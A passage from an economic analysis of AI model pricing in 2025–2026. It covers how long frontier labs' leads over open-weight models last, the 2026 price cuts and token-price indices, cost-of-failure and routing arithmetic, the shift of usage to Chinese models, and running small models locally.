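| 60% | $2.00 | $2.10 | 7 times |
| 75% | $0.50 | $0.60 | 2 times |
| 80% | $0 | $0.10 | a loss |

The lab's model is as good in the last row as in the first and costs the same to run, but it has lost its lead over the rival. The same lead is also worth much more to some customers than to others. If success is worth $100 to a customer, the lab facing a 60 per cent rival can charge $20.10. If success is worth 50 cents, the lab can charge no more than $0.20, which doesn't cover its costs.

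The best alternative may well be another closed model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Some customers switch between such rivals. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, told Axios that billions of dollars can shift from one provider to another within a month of a new model's release. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Kharazian as calling the spending "not particularly sticky".

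Labs can try to make it harder for customers to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that as tokens become a commodity, profits move to things that are hard to replace, such as the stored memory of past work and the connections between a model and a company's software. A lab that has these can keep some markup after it loses its lead in ability.

### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight release lagged behind closed models. The lag runs from the first date on which a closed model on sale scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time, to the date on which the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95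 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

These are the shortest lags the method can produce, because it measures each one on the day the open-weight model catches up. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, 29 more than at its release. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters for safety or strategy but not for prices, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

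How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the kind of work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, found that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at about four months. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the research group METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. On Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, the gap would close in about eleven months. Few trends in this field last that long, so I would not base a business plan on this projection.

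A benchmark score is also only a rough guide to when an open-weight model becomes a real alternative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, since each benchmark reflects the models of its time. They say almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business. If so, R1 did little to reduce the labs' premium in 2025 despite its high scores, and the models of 2026 are a much greater threat to it.

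### Recovering a training cost within the lead

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run, and sells 100 trillion tokens a month. Suppose the price falls to the $1 computing cost on the day an open-weight model catches up. The lab then has to recover the $1 billion before that day. With a three-month lead, it sells 300 trillion tokens, so it needs $3.33 per million tokens on top of the computing cost. The last column assumes that sales start at zero and rise steadily to 100 trillion tokens a month over three months.

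| Length of lead | Price needed with steady sales | Price needed if sales build up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $4.33 | $7.67 |
| 6 months | $2.67 | $3.22 |
| 12 months | $1.83 | $1.95 |

Slow adoption nearly doubles the price a lab needs to charge when its lead over open-weight models is three months, but barely changes it when the lead is a year. Labs therefore have a strong reason to move customers to a new model quickly.

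In practice, the price may not fall all the way to cost. If the lab kept a 20 per cent markup after losing its lead, it would earn another $20 million a month. Over the following year, that would cover about a quarter of the training cost.

The lab can also release a successor. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Customers stayed with Anthropic and switched to the model that still had a lead. But each successor must also be paid for. If the hypothetical lab spends $1 billion on training a new model every six months and open-weight rivals match each one after three months, it has a lead only half the time and needs to charge $4.33 during that time. If rivals take six months or longer, it always has a lead and needs to charge only $2.67.

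### How a closed seller should reprice

A lab that cuts every price to compete with an open-weight rival loses revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) offers a starting point for finding a better response. In its model, a single seller serves users who each have many tasks of differing value. Spending more tokens on a task improves the result, with diminishing returns. The seller cannot see what anyone's tasks are worth.

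That looks hopelessly complicated, but under a standard assumption about how tokens improve results, a single number describes each user's demand:

*θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β)*

Here *wᵢ* is the value the user places on accuracy in task *i*, while *α* and *β* measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. If *α* and *β* add up to one half, two users have the same *θ* when one has a quarter as many tasks as the other but values accuracy twice as much in each, and they should buy the same total number of tokens. The seller can therefore offer a few plans with different token budgets and let users sort themselves by *θ*. It has to make the small plans unattractive to heavy users, who would otherwise choose them to save money.

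The same economists' *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026) adds open-source rivals. According to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview-style summary from the Toulouse School of Economics, low-value users take the cheap open model and high-value users stay with the premium one. The users in between might leave or split their work between sellers, so the closed lab should lower its prices for them.

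In a hypothetical example, the lab has three customers. Before the rival arrives, the lab charges them $20, $120 and $1,000 a month, and serving them costs $6, $30 and $250 respectively.

| Customer | Value of closed model | Value of open model | Price of open model | Most the lab can now charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $30 | $28 | $3 | $5 |
| Small firm | $200 | $150 | $15 | $65 |
| Law firm | $2,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $1,100 |

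The lab should accept losing the student, since $5 doesn't cover the cost of service. It should cut the small firm's price from $120 to $65 or a little less, and keep the law firm's price the same. The law firm might then switch to the $65 plan, so the lab has to limit that plan's token budget or exclude its best model. TSE cites a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which reserved its advanced reasoning for subscribers paying $200 a month.

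This works less well for the API, where labs charge every developer the same price per token and cannot easily single out customers in the middle of the market. But they can sell a cheaper model that appeals mainly to those customers.

### The price cuts of 2026

Until 2026, closed labs seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. They competed by offering better models for the same money. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Closed labs also sold smaller models at low prices, which could win customers back from open-weight models. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens fell in late 2025 after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming.

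OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in late July 2026, according to *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The report quotes Charles-Henry Monchau, chief investment officer of the Swiss group Syz, who said cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 had forced American labs to cut prices. Some of the pressure came from other American companies. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI, Meta puts pricing squeeze on Anthropic, OpenAI* describes how Meta, with its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and SpaceX's AI business joined the competition on price.

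Competition intensified on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the cost of their predecessors for its top business customers, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on its value for money the day before, and the new releases wiped out much of that advantage within 24 hours. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released the same month, cost less than the company's previous flagship and beat it on several benchmarks.

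OpenAI's cuts fit the theory of Bergemann and colleagues fairly well, since its highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index was GPT-6 Astra, not Sol or Luna. Anthropic's cuts don't fit, because Opus 5.5 shared first place on that index and the theory predicts that Anthropic would protect the price of its top model. Competition from OpenAI is the likelier explanation for Anthropic's cuts, because no open-weight model had reached Opus 5.5's level.

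### What the token price indices measure

Silicon Data, a firm that tracks processor and token prices, publishes the most widely quoted measure of what buyers pay, the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The index averages the price of a million tokens across open-weight and closed models, weighting each by use. Phillips reports that it peaked at $2.07 in late May 2026. By 21 November it had fallen 69 per cent, to $0.65.

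This index can fall without any seller cutting its price. If a market has a frontier model at $3 per million tokens and an open-weight model at $0.30, and the frontier model handles 65 per cent of tokens, the average price is $2.06. If the frontier model's share drops to 25 per cent and neither price changes, the average falls to $0.98. If both sellers instead halve their prices and keep their shares, it falls to $1.03. The two results are almost the same, but if total use is unchanged, the frontier lab loses most of its token sales in the first case, while in the second it sells as many tokens as before at half the price.

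Changes in the mix of models can also raise the index. It more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Token烧不动了？*, an article by 叶 on a Chinese financial news site. When the index began to slip in June, Silicon Data suggested that the move towards expensive closed models might be slowing, which implies that this move had driven at least part of the rise. Some of the later fall therefore only reversed this earlier increase.

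Ramp's index helps to separate the causes because it covers only what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who switches to Kimi therefore doesn't lower the average by paying less there. Even so, Phillips reports that the index fell 48 per cent between its peak of $1.22 in late February and October, which means businesses were paying the two leading labs about half as much per token.

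List-price cuts explain only part of that. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* on 9 September that Ramp's measure had already fallen 41 per cent since March, so most of the decline came before the releases of 22 September. Customers may have moved to the labs' own cheaper models. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, said caching also contributed, because automated agents hold long exchanges that repeat much of the same text. More caching lowers the average price of a token without reducing any lab's ability to charge for new work.

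Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, attributes the price decline across the wider market both to customers sending work to open models and to the labs' own price cuts. He is probably right, but the public index doesn't show how much each contributed. Silicon Data's customer portal has separate series for open and closed models, which would answer much of that question. The company also draws its usage figures partly from routing services like OpenRouter, so the index may overstate how far companies in general have moved to cheaper models.

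### Whether low prices will last

Prices could rise again if cheap models depend on support that later ends. Some of that support comes from frontier labs, since developers of cheap models can train on the answers of leading models. If frontier labs blocked this, or did less research because they had lost revenue, those developers would have less to learn from. Cheap models might then fall further behind, or the whole field might advance more slowly.

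Developers of open-weight models also have to pay for training. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to estimate what openness is worth to developers. They estimated that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs incurred at the time. Developers therefore seem to publish weights in the hope of later gains, and they could stop if those gains don't arrive. They could also use a licence that requires hosts to share revenue with them, which Brand and Lambert discuss in *Podcast #21* (2026). Such a licence would help pay for training, but it would raise hosts' costs and therefore prices.

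Some hosts may also be selling at a loss, and such subsidies have ended before. On 1 June 2026 GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, began charging by the token instead of by the request, and some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold. Closed labs may also have room to raise prices. TSE argues that their simple per-token API prices suit a company that puts growth ahead of immediate profit.

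These arguments are stronger for future models than for existing ones. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If every open-weight lab closed, hosts would still compete to sell Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the price of its level of ability would stay near the cost of computing. Prices would also stay below their old level if hosts stopped selling at a loss. For example, if hosts had been charging half their computing costs and then doubled their prices, a discount of 87 to 90 per cent would shrink to between 74 and 80 per cent.

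New American export controls are a more immediate threat to the next generation of cheap models. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

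The frontier labs' lead would grow longer if Moonshot released models less often. Suppose each Moonshot model is 64 days behind when it is released, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The lag would grow to about eight months before the next release reduced it if Moonshot released a model every six months, and to about 14 months if it released one every year.

That calculation assumes that nobody would replace the Chinese labs. The rule requires licences but does not ban all remote access, and American hosts can still run Chinese weights that are already public. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in early December, so if Amazon keeps releasing models of that standard, losing the Chinese labs would only increase the lag from three months to about six. Amazon has a good reason to keep releasing them, because it rents out processors and can earn money from running a model whose weights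 it gives away.

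## Which work moves to cheaper models and which stays with the frontier

Cheaper models hurt the frontier labs only if customers switch to them. A customer who switches pays less for each run but may lose more money to mistakes, so the choice depends on both the price of the models and the cost of a mistake.

### The cost of a failed job

A buyer can compare two models by adding the expected cost of failure to the price:

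*expected cost of a job = price of a run + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure*

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. A frontier model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes about 61 per cent of its jobs (0.99^50). A cheaper model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes about 36 per cent.

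A run costs $1 on the frontier model and $0.10 on the cheaper one. If each failure costs $20, perhaps because an employee has to redo the work, the frontier model is cheaper overall:

| Cost of each failure | Frontier model, expected cost per job | Cheaper model, expected cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.39 | $0.74 |
| $3.74 | $2.48 | $2.48 |
| $20 | $8.90 | $12.82 |
| $100 | $40.50 | $63.68 |

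The cheaper model is the better choice when a failure costs less than about $3.74, which is the $0.90 difference in price divided by the 24-point difference in success rate. Even if the cheaper model were free, that threshold would rise only to $4.15. To be the better choice for the $20 job at its current price, it would have to get about 98.85 per cent of steps right, which means closing most of the gap in reliability.

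The sum changes if the buyer can detect a failure and run the job again. With a free and perfect check, a finished job costs $1.65 on the frontier model and only $0.27 on the cheaper one. If a person has to inspect every result, though, the cheaper model's extra failures use up extra inspections. The two models then cost the same when an inspection costs about $1.26, or some 75 seconds of an employee paid $60 an hour. (This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice a model may well make the same mistake twice.)

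Work where mistakes are harmless or easy to catch automatically should therefore move to cheaper models, while long jobs whose results somebody has to check by hand should stay with frontier models.

### Which uses buy which ability

Data from OpenRouter fit this prediction, though not perfectly. Demirer and colleagues used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 1, to calculate the average ability of the models customers chose for each type of work in the month to 6 December 2025. The average was highest for programming, at 0.51, followed by science at 0.47. It was 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

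The prices customers paid are harder to explain. Translation was cheap, as one would expect, at an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, but legal work was slightly cheaper, at $0.16. The most expensive use, at $1.40, was search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a website's place in search results. Demirer and colleagues class this as a high-stakes use, which is hard to accept when legal work, where mistakes can be ruinous, costs about a ninth as much. Perhaps much of the legal work is sorting documents in bulk before a lawyer reads the important ones.

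Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Its *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026) reports that back-office and recruiting work cost far more per token than personal assistants or coding agents, and attributes the difference to the consequences of a wrong answer. The low cost per token of coding agents seems at odds with programmers' choice of the most capable models on OpenRouter. The discount for cached input may explain it, since coding agents resend much of the same code.

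Most tokens, however, came from models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on Microsoft's Azure cloud. So part of the pessimists' prediction, that routine work won't run on the best models, was already true in 2025, when the labs were growing fast. Much of this work ran on the labs' own smaller models, which cheap rivals threaten first.

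As models became cheaper in 2025, customers on the whole switched to better ones instead of paying less per token. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January and from one that scored 0.44 at the end of the year, while the average price of input tokens stayed close to $1 per million.

### One model or many

Most companies do not divide their work much between models. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were trying out alternatives rather than assigning each task to the most suitable model.

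In Vercel's figures for May 2026, by contrast, most applications that handled at least a million requests used 11 or more models. The two findings are compatible, because Demirer and colleagues counted every firm equally, regardless of usage, while Vercel's figure covers its heaviest users. Azure also sold few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time. A small firm gains little from managing several models, but a heavy user can save a lot of money, and heavy users account for most of the tokens.

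### Launches that replaced a model and launches that added usage

If users were switching from expensive models to cheap ones, use of the expensive ones should have dropped when a good cheap model came out. Demirer and colleagues looked for such a drop by tracking the most popular models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after each of six launches.

Use of an older model dropped when the same lab released a better one. Users moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then to Claude 4 Sonnet, although many customers stayed with 3.7. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

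Cheap new models appear to have taken little use from their rivals on OpenRouter. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total use of OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and its rivals lost little. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took few visible users from other popular models. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's cheap programming model, won a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025, yet use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend. A model's share can therefore fall sharply even if its use does not.

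These results are encouraging for the labs, but there are two reasons to be careful with them. Grok Code Fast 1 was free on Roo Code, a popular programming tool, and free tokens attract work that nobody would have paid for. A 20-day window also misses customers who take months to test a replacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, caused no sudden drop in the use of other models, but growth in the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 flattened as Gemini gained users.

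MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop, repeats the finding that new models seldom draw users from other developers' models. There was a clear exception in July. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half that month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Unless total use by personal assistants more than doubled in the same month, Google lost tokens, so DeepSeek probably took over work that other models had been doing.

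### Routing

A company can use routing software to send each request to the cheapest model that is likely to handle it. The simplest routers follow fixed rules, such as sending all translation to a cheap model. Others use a small model to estimate how hard each request is. A router can also try the cheap model first, test the answer and pass the request to a frontier model if the answer fails.

Axios lists routine coding, summarisation, data extraction and customer service as work that businesses can give to cheaper models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that frontier AI was excessive for everyday work and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less.

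Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a month to a frontier model at 5 cents each and pays $500. A cheaper model costs half a cent per request and can handle 8,000 of them. If a router sends those 8,000 to the cheaper model and the rest to the frontier model without error, the company pays $40 for the easy requests and $100 for the hard ones, so its bill falls by 72 per cent to $140.

The frontier lab now handles only a fifth of the requests but receives 71 per cent of the spending. Its revenue from this customer has nevertheless fallen from $500 to $100. A lab can therefore keep a high share of a customer's spending and still lose revenue if the customer spends less in total.

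Mistakes by the router can quickly use up the savings. If each failure costs the company $5, sending 73 of the 2,000 hard requests to the cheap model wipes out the saving. To save money, the router has to recognise more than 96 per cent of the hard requests, which is difficult because a request can look easy until a model gets it wrong. Companies with costly failures may reasonably decide to use the frontier model for every request.

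### The rise of Chinese models in 2026

Open-weight models handled about 25 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, down from 45 per cent in August. Aubakirova and colleagues estimated the share at about a third in late 2025 and thought it had settled at roughly 30 per cent.

That equilibrium lasted only a few months. Tunguz found that by June 2026 open-weight models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. Most of the growth came from China. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* cites an analysis by the consultancy Juniper Research that puts the turning point in February, when Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models processed 2.94 trillion. Juniper also found that leading providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handled 30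 per cent of the platform's work, down from 70 per cent a year earlier.

American customers also switched to Chinese models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* that these models accounted for about 58 per cent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in July, triple the share in mid-January.

By November the Chinese lead was larger still. Yicai Global reported that in the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens and three American ones processed 19 trillion. These were the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, which handled 210 trillion tokens that week. The six Chinese models therefore had 85 per cent of the top nine's tokens and 53 per cent of the platform's total. Models outside the top nine, of any nationality, processed the remaining tokens, nearly 80 trillion. A single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017,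 processed 65 trillion.

American labs lost most of their share of OpenRouter but sold more tokens on it, because total usage had grown. A year earlier, all the models on the platform together processed 7.18 trillion tokens a week, well under half of what the three American models handled in November 2026.

Some of the tokens processed by Chinese models were free, so token counts are weak evidence of what customers would pay for. Dataconomy reports that giveaways by programming tools, including Cline, raised the count for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. The model was still capable, scoring 80.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

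### Tokens and money

Data from Vercel's gateway provide a second measure of the same shift. The gateway serves applications that customers already use, and Vercel estimates each model's share of both spending and tokens. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

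| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The surge was evidently not limited to OpenRouter. But closed models still received 86 per cent of spending in August, when the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic had 32 per cent of the gateway's tokens and 61 per cent of the spending in June.

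The trend makes the labs' position look less secure. Use of open-weight models nearly tripled between April and June while spending on them stayed tiny, but their share of spending then more than tripled in two months. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2 per cent in August. Given that fall and the labs' smaller share of spending, the gateway's total volume would have had to grow by about 38 per cent that month to keep spending on closed models level. It had grown by 29 per cent in June. Spending on closed models through Vercel may therefore have fallen in August, even though they still took most of the money.

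A similar change took place on OpenRouter over a longer period. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open-weight models accounted for about 21 per cent of the platform's tokens but only 4 per cent of its revenue between May and September 2025. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the platform and DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. By October 2026, the open-weight share of spending was 28 per cent, according to Nicolas's figures. The two estimates use different methods, but that can't explain all of a sevenfold rise.

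Databricks, a data software company whose gateway thousands of businesses use, calculates spending shares from published list prices. These shares can overstate what closed labs receive because they don't account for private discounts to large customers.

Evidence from outside the gateways is thinner. The Azure records that Demirer and colleagues studied stop in June 2025, before the surge, and cover only a selected group of customers and a restricted set of models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts company spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe the market is booming. Even so, the increase suggests that companies did not use cheap models mainly to cut their budgets, but the total doesn't show how much of the extra money went to the frontier labs.

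Constellation Research sensibly warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Companies that buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider don't appear in gateway data, and they have probably switched less. Gateway data may still be an early sign of what other companies will do, because gateway customers can change models with little effort.

### What buyers could save

Before the surge, Nagle and Yue estimated how much money customers could have saved by switching to open-weight models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark than each closed model in use on OpenRouter. If they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's usage moved to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the possible replacements.

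For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, even though Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. Qwen also scored higher on the GPQA science questions (0.75 against 0.67) and on a programming benchmark.

Across all the comparisons, switching would have cut the average price by about 71 per cent and raised average scores by 14 per cent. Nagle and Yue applied a saving of 70.6 per cent to the whole market for model access, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, and got a total saving of $24.8 billion a year. Using their other estimates of the market's size and the possible percentage saving, the total ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

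The labs would lose more revenue than customers saved, because customers who switched would still pay a host to run the cheaper model. A customer who switched from GPT-4.1, for example, would save $1.82 per million tokens, while OpenAI would lose $2.00.

The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what customers could have gained. It extends the behaviour of OpenRouter's users to a market at least about a hundred times larger. Nagle and Yue think this makes their result cautious, since people who choose OpenRouter are probably more open to alternatives than most. But the calculation holds prices fixed, although closed labs would surely cut theirs before losing most of their customers. It also compares prices per token, so it misses cases where the cheaper model needs more tokens to do the same job.

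Nagle and Yue point out that customers could also get some of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. They estimated that if open-weight models had disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of equal ability, those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. The increase was this small because labs already sold cheap models such as Google's Flash Lite. So in 2025, the labs' own small models were already doing much of what open-weight models could do.

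### Why buyers stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue also found that open-weight models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than similar closed ones, after controlling for price and benchmark scores. They list possible reasons but could not measure how much each matters. The rapid change in 2026 helps narrow down the reasons.

Some of the supposed waste may be sensible spending. In the GPT-4.1 example, a 2,000-token request costs about a third of a cent more on the closed model. If a failure costs the customer $1, GPT-4.1 is worth the extra money if it succeeds even 0.4 percentage points more often. Benchmarks can easily miss a difference that small, and they are a poor guide to style, safety or how a model behaves on a company's own documents. The blogger whoisnnamdi likewise argues in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that buyers of model access care about far more than measured intelligence.

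Switching also takes work, because engineers have to rewrite prompts they tuned to one model and then test the results. A company that uses 100 million tokens a month would save $182 a month by switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, which wouldn't pay for many hours of an engineer's time. At a thousand times that usage, the company would save $182,000 a month, which would easily cover the work. This may be why the largest applications on Vercel use so many models while most firms on Azure used one.

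Switching models can't be very difficult for gateway customers. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Many of these customers may be upgrading from one Claude model to the next, which is easier than changing supplier because the contract and much of the surrounding software stay the same.

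Trust and security matter more to some buyers than to others. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model could send their queries abroad even when it ran on their own machines. Both beliefs confuse the model with the company that hosts it. An American host can run Chinese weights without sending anything to China. Better information should gradually correct these beliefs, and the 58 per cent share among American companies on OpenRouter suggests that they already fail to deter many developers. A bank or government department may still refuse a Chinese model because of concerns about what its developer trained it to do, which changing the host would not address.

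Support and legal responsibility are likely to last longer as reasons to stay with frontier labs. A large lab can offer a contract, a support team and somebody to hold liable, while a small host may offer none of these. They reduce the buyer's losses when something goes wrong, so they can justify a higher price even if the two models fail equally often. The employee who chooses the model also has a personal reason to be cautious. Nagle and Yue recall the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and expect to hear the same of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a cloud company with a good reputation can offer the same contract and support for an open-weight model, and the customer would then pay it for that reassurance instead of the frontier lab.

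## Running small models on local machines instead of in data centres

Local inference means running a model on a laptop, phone or office server. It could hurt both AI labs and the owners of data centres. If a company replaces Claude with an open-weight model that it rents from a host, Anthropic loses revenue, but the model still runs in a data centre. If the company instead runs a small open-weight model on its employees' laptops, the data centre loses that business too.

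### What a laptop or phone can run

A machine can only run models whose weights fit in its memory. Stored at 4-bit precision, each parameter takes up half a byte. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested a Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, enough for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 60 GB, but not for DeepSeek-V3, which would need 336 GB. They also tested an iPhone 16 Pro, whose 8 GB can hold at most about 14 billion parameters.

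Memory speed limits how fast a laptop can generate text, because it has to read the model from memory for each token and usually has only its owner's request to work on, so it can't share each read across a batch of requests. The M4 Max chip in a Mac reads 546 GB a second, the iPhone 60 GB and Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor, 8,000 GB. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 GB, so the Mac can generate at most 273 tokens a second and the iPhone 30. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues timed a model of this size, an answer took 3.5 seconds on the Mac and 37 seconds on the phone, roughly in line with the difference in memory speed.

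Power use matters most on a phone. The iPhone drew about 10 watts and used about 350 joules per answer, so a 14 watt-hour battery would run out after about 140 answers.

Long texts also need a large KV cache, which the machine rereads for every token it generates. If the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token, a 100,000-token document adds 25 GB. That rules out the phone, and reading the cache alone would limit the Mac to fewer than 22 tokens a second.

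### How many questions small models answered well

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who work at Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI, wanted to know how much of today's AI work could move to local machines. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. Half the questions were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge. The researchers ran the models on eight kinds of processor, from the M4 Max to the B200, and recorded the power each one drew. They then calculated:

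*intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts*

The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3 per cent of the questions well. Picking the best small model for each question raised the share to 88.7 per cent. The higher figure is the headline result, but the lower one is a better guide to what one laptop can do, because reaching the higher one requires knowing in advance which model will be right. Luck also inflates the higher figure. One of the multiple-choice tests offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Real models do much better than guessing, and they tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains only part of the gain.

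The result for everyday prompts also needs careful interpretation. Another AI model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. gpt-oss-120b scored 89 per cent and GPT-5 scored 82 per cent. Everyday questions are probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, which is encouraging for local use but means the scores don't show that gpt-oss-120b is better than GPT-5. On the reasoning problems, where the answers can be checked, gpt-oss-120b got 65 per cent right.

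Small models have improved quickly. The best one that could run locally answered 23.2 per cent of the questions well in 2023, 48.7 per cent in 2024 and 71.3 per cent in 2025. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The number of correct answers per joule rose more, about 18-fold over a slightly different period, because newer chips also finish sooner.

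### What splitting the work saves

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day of 80.2 million requests. A router sent each request either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre processor that handled 16 requests at a time. If the router made a mistake, the large model answered the request. The table shows the savings compared with sending every request to the large model.

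| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 80% accurate | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% accurate | 48% | 47% | 45% |

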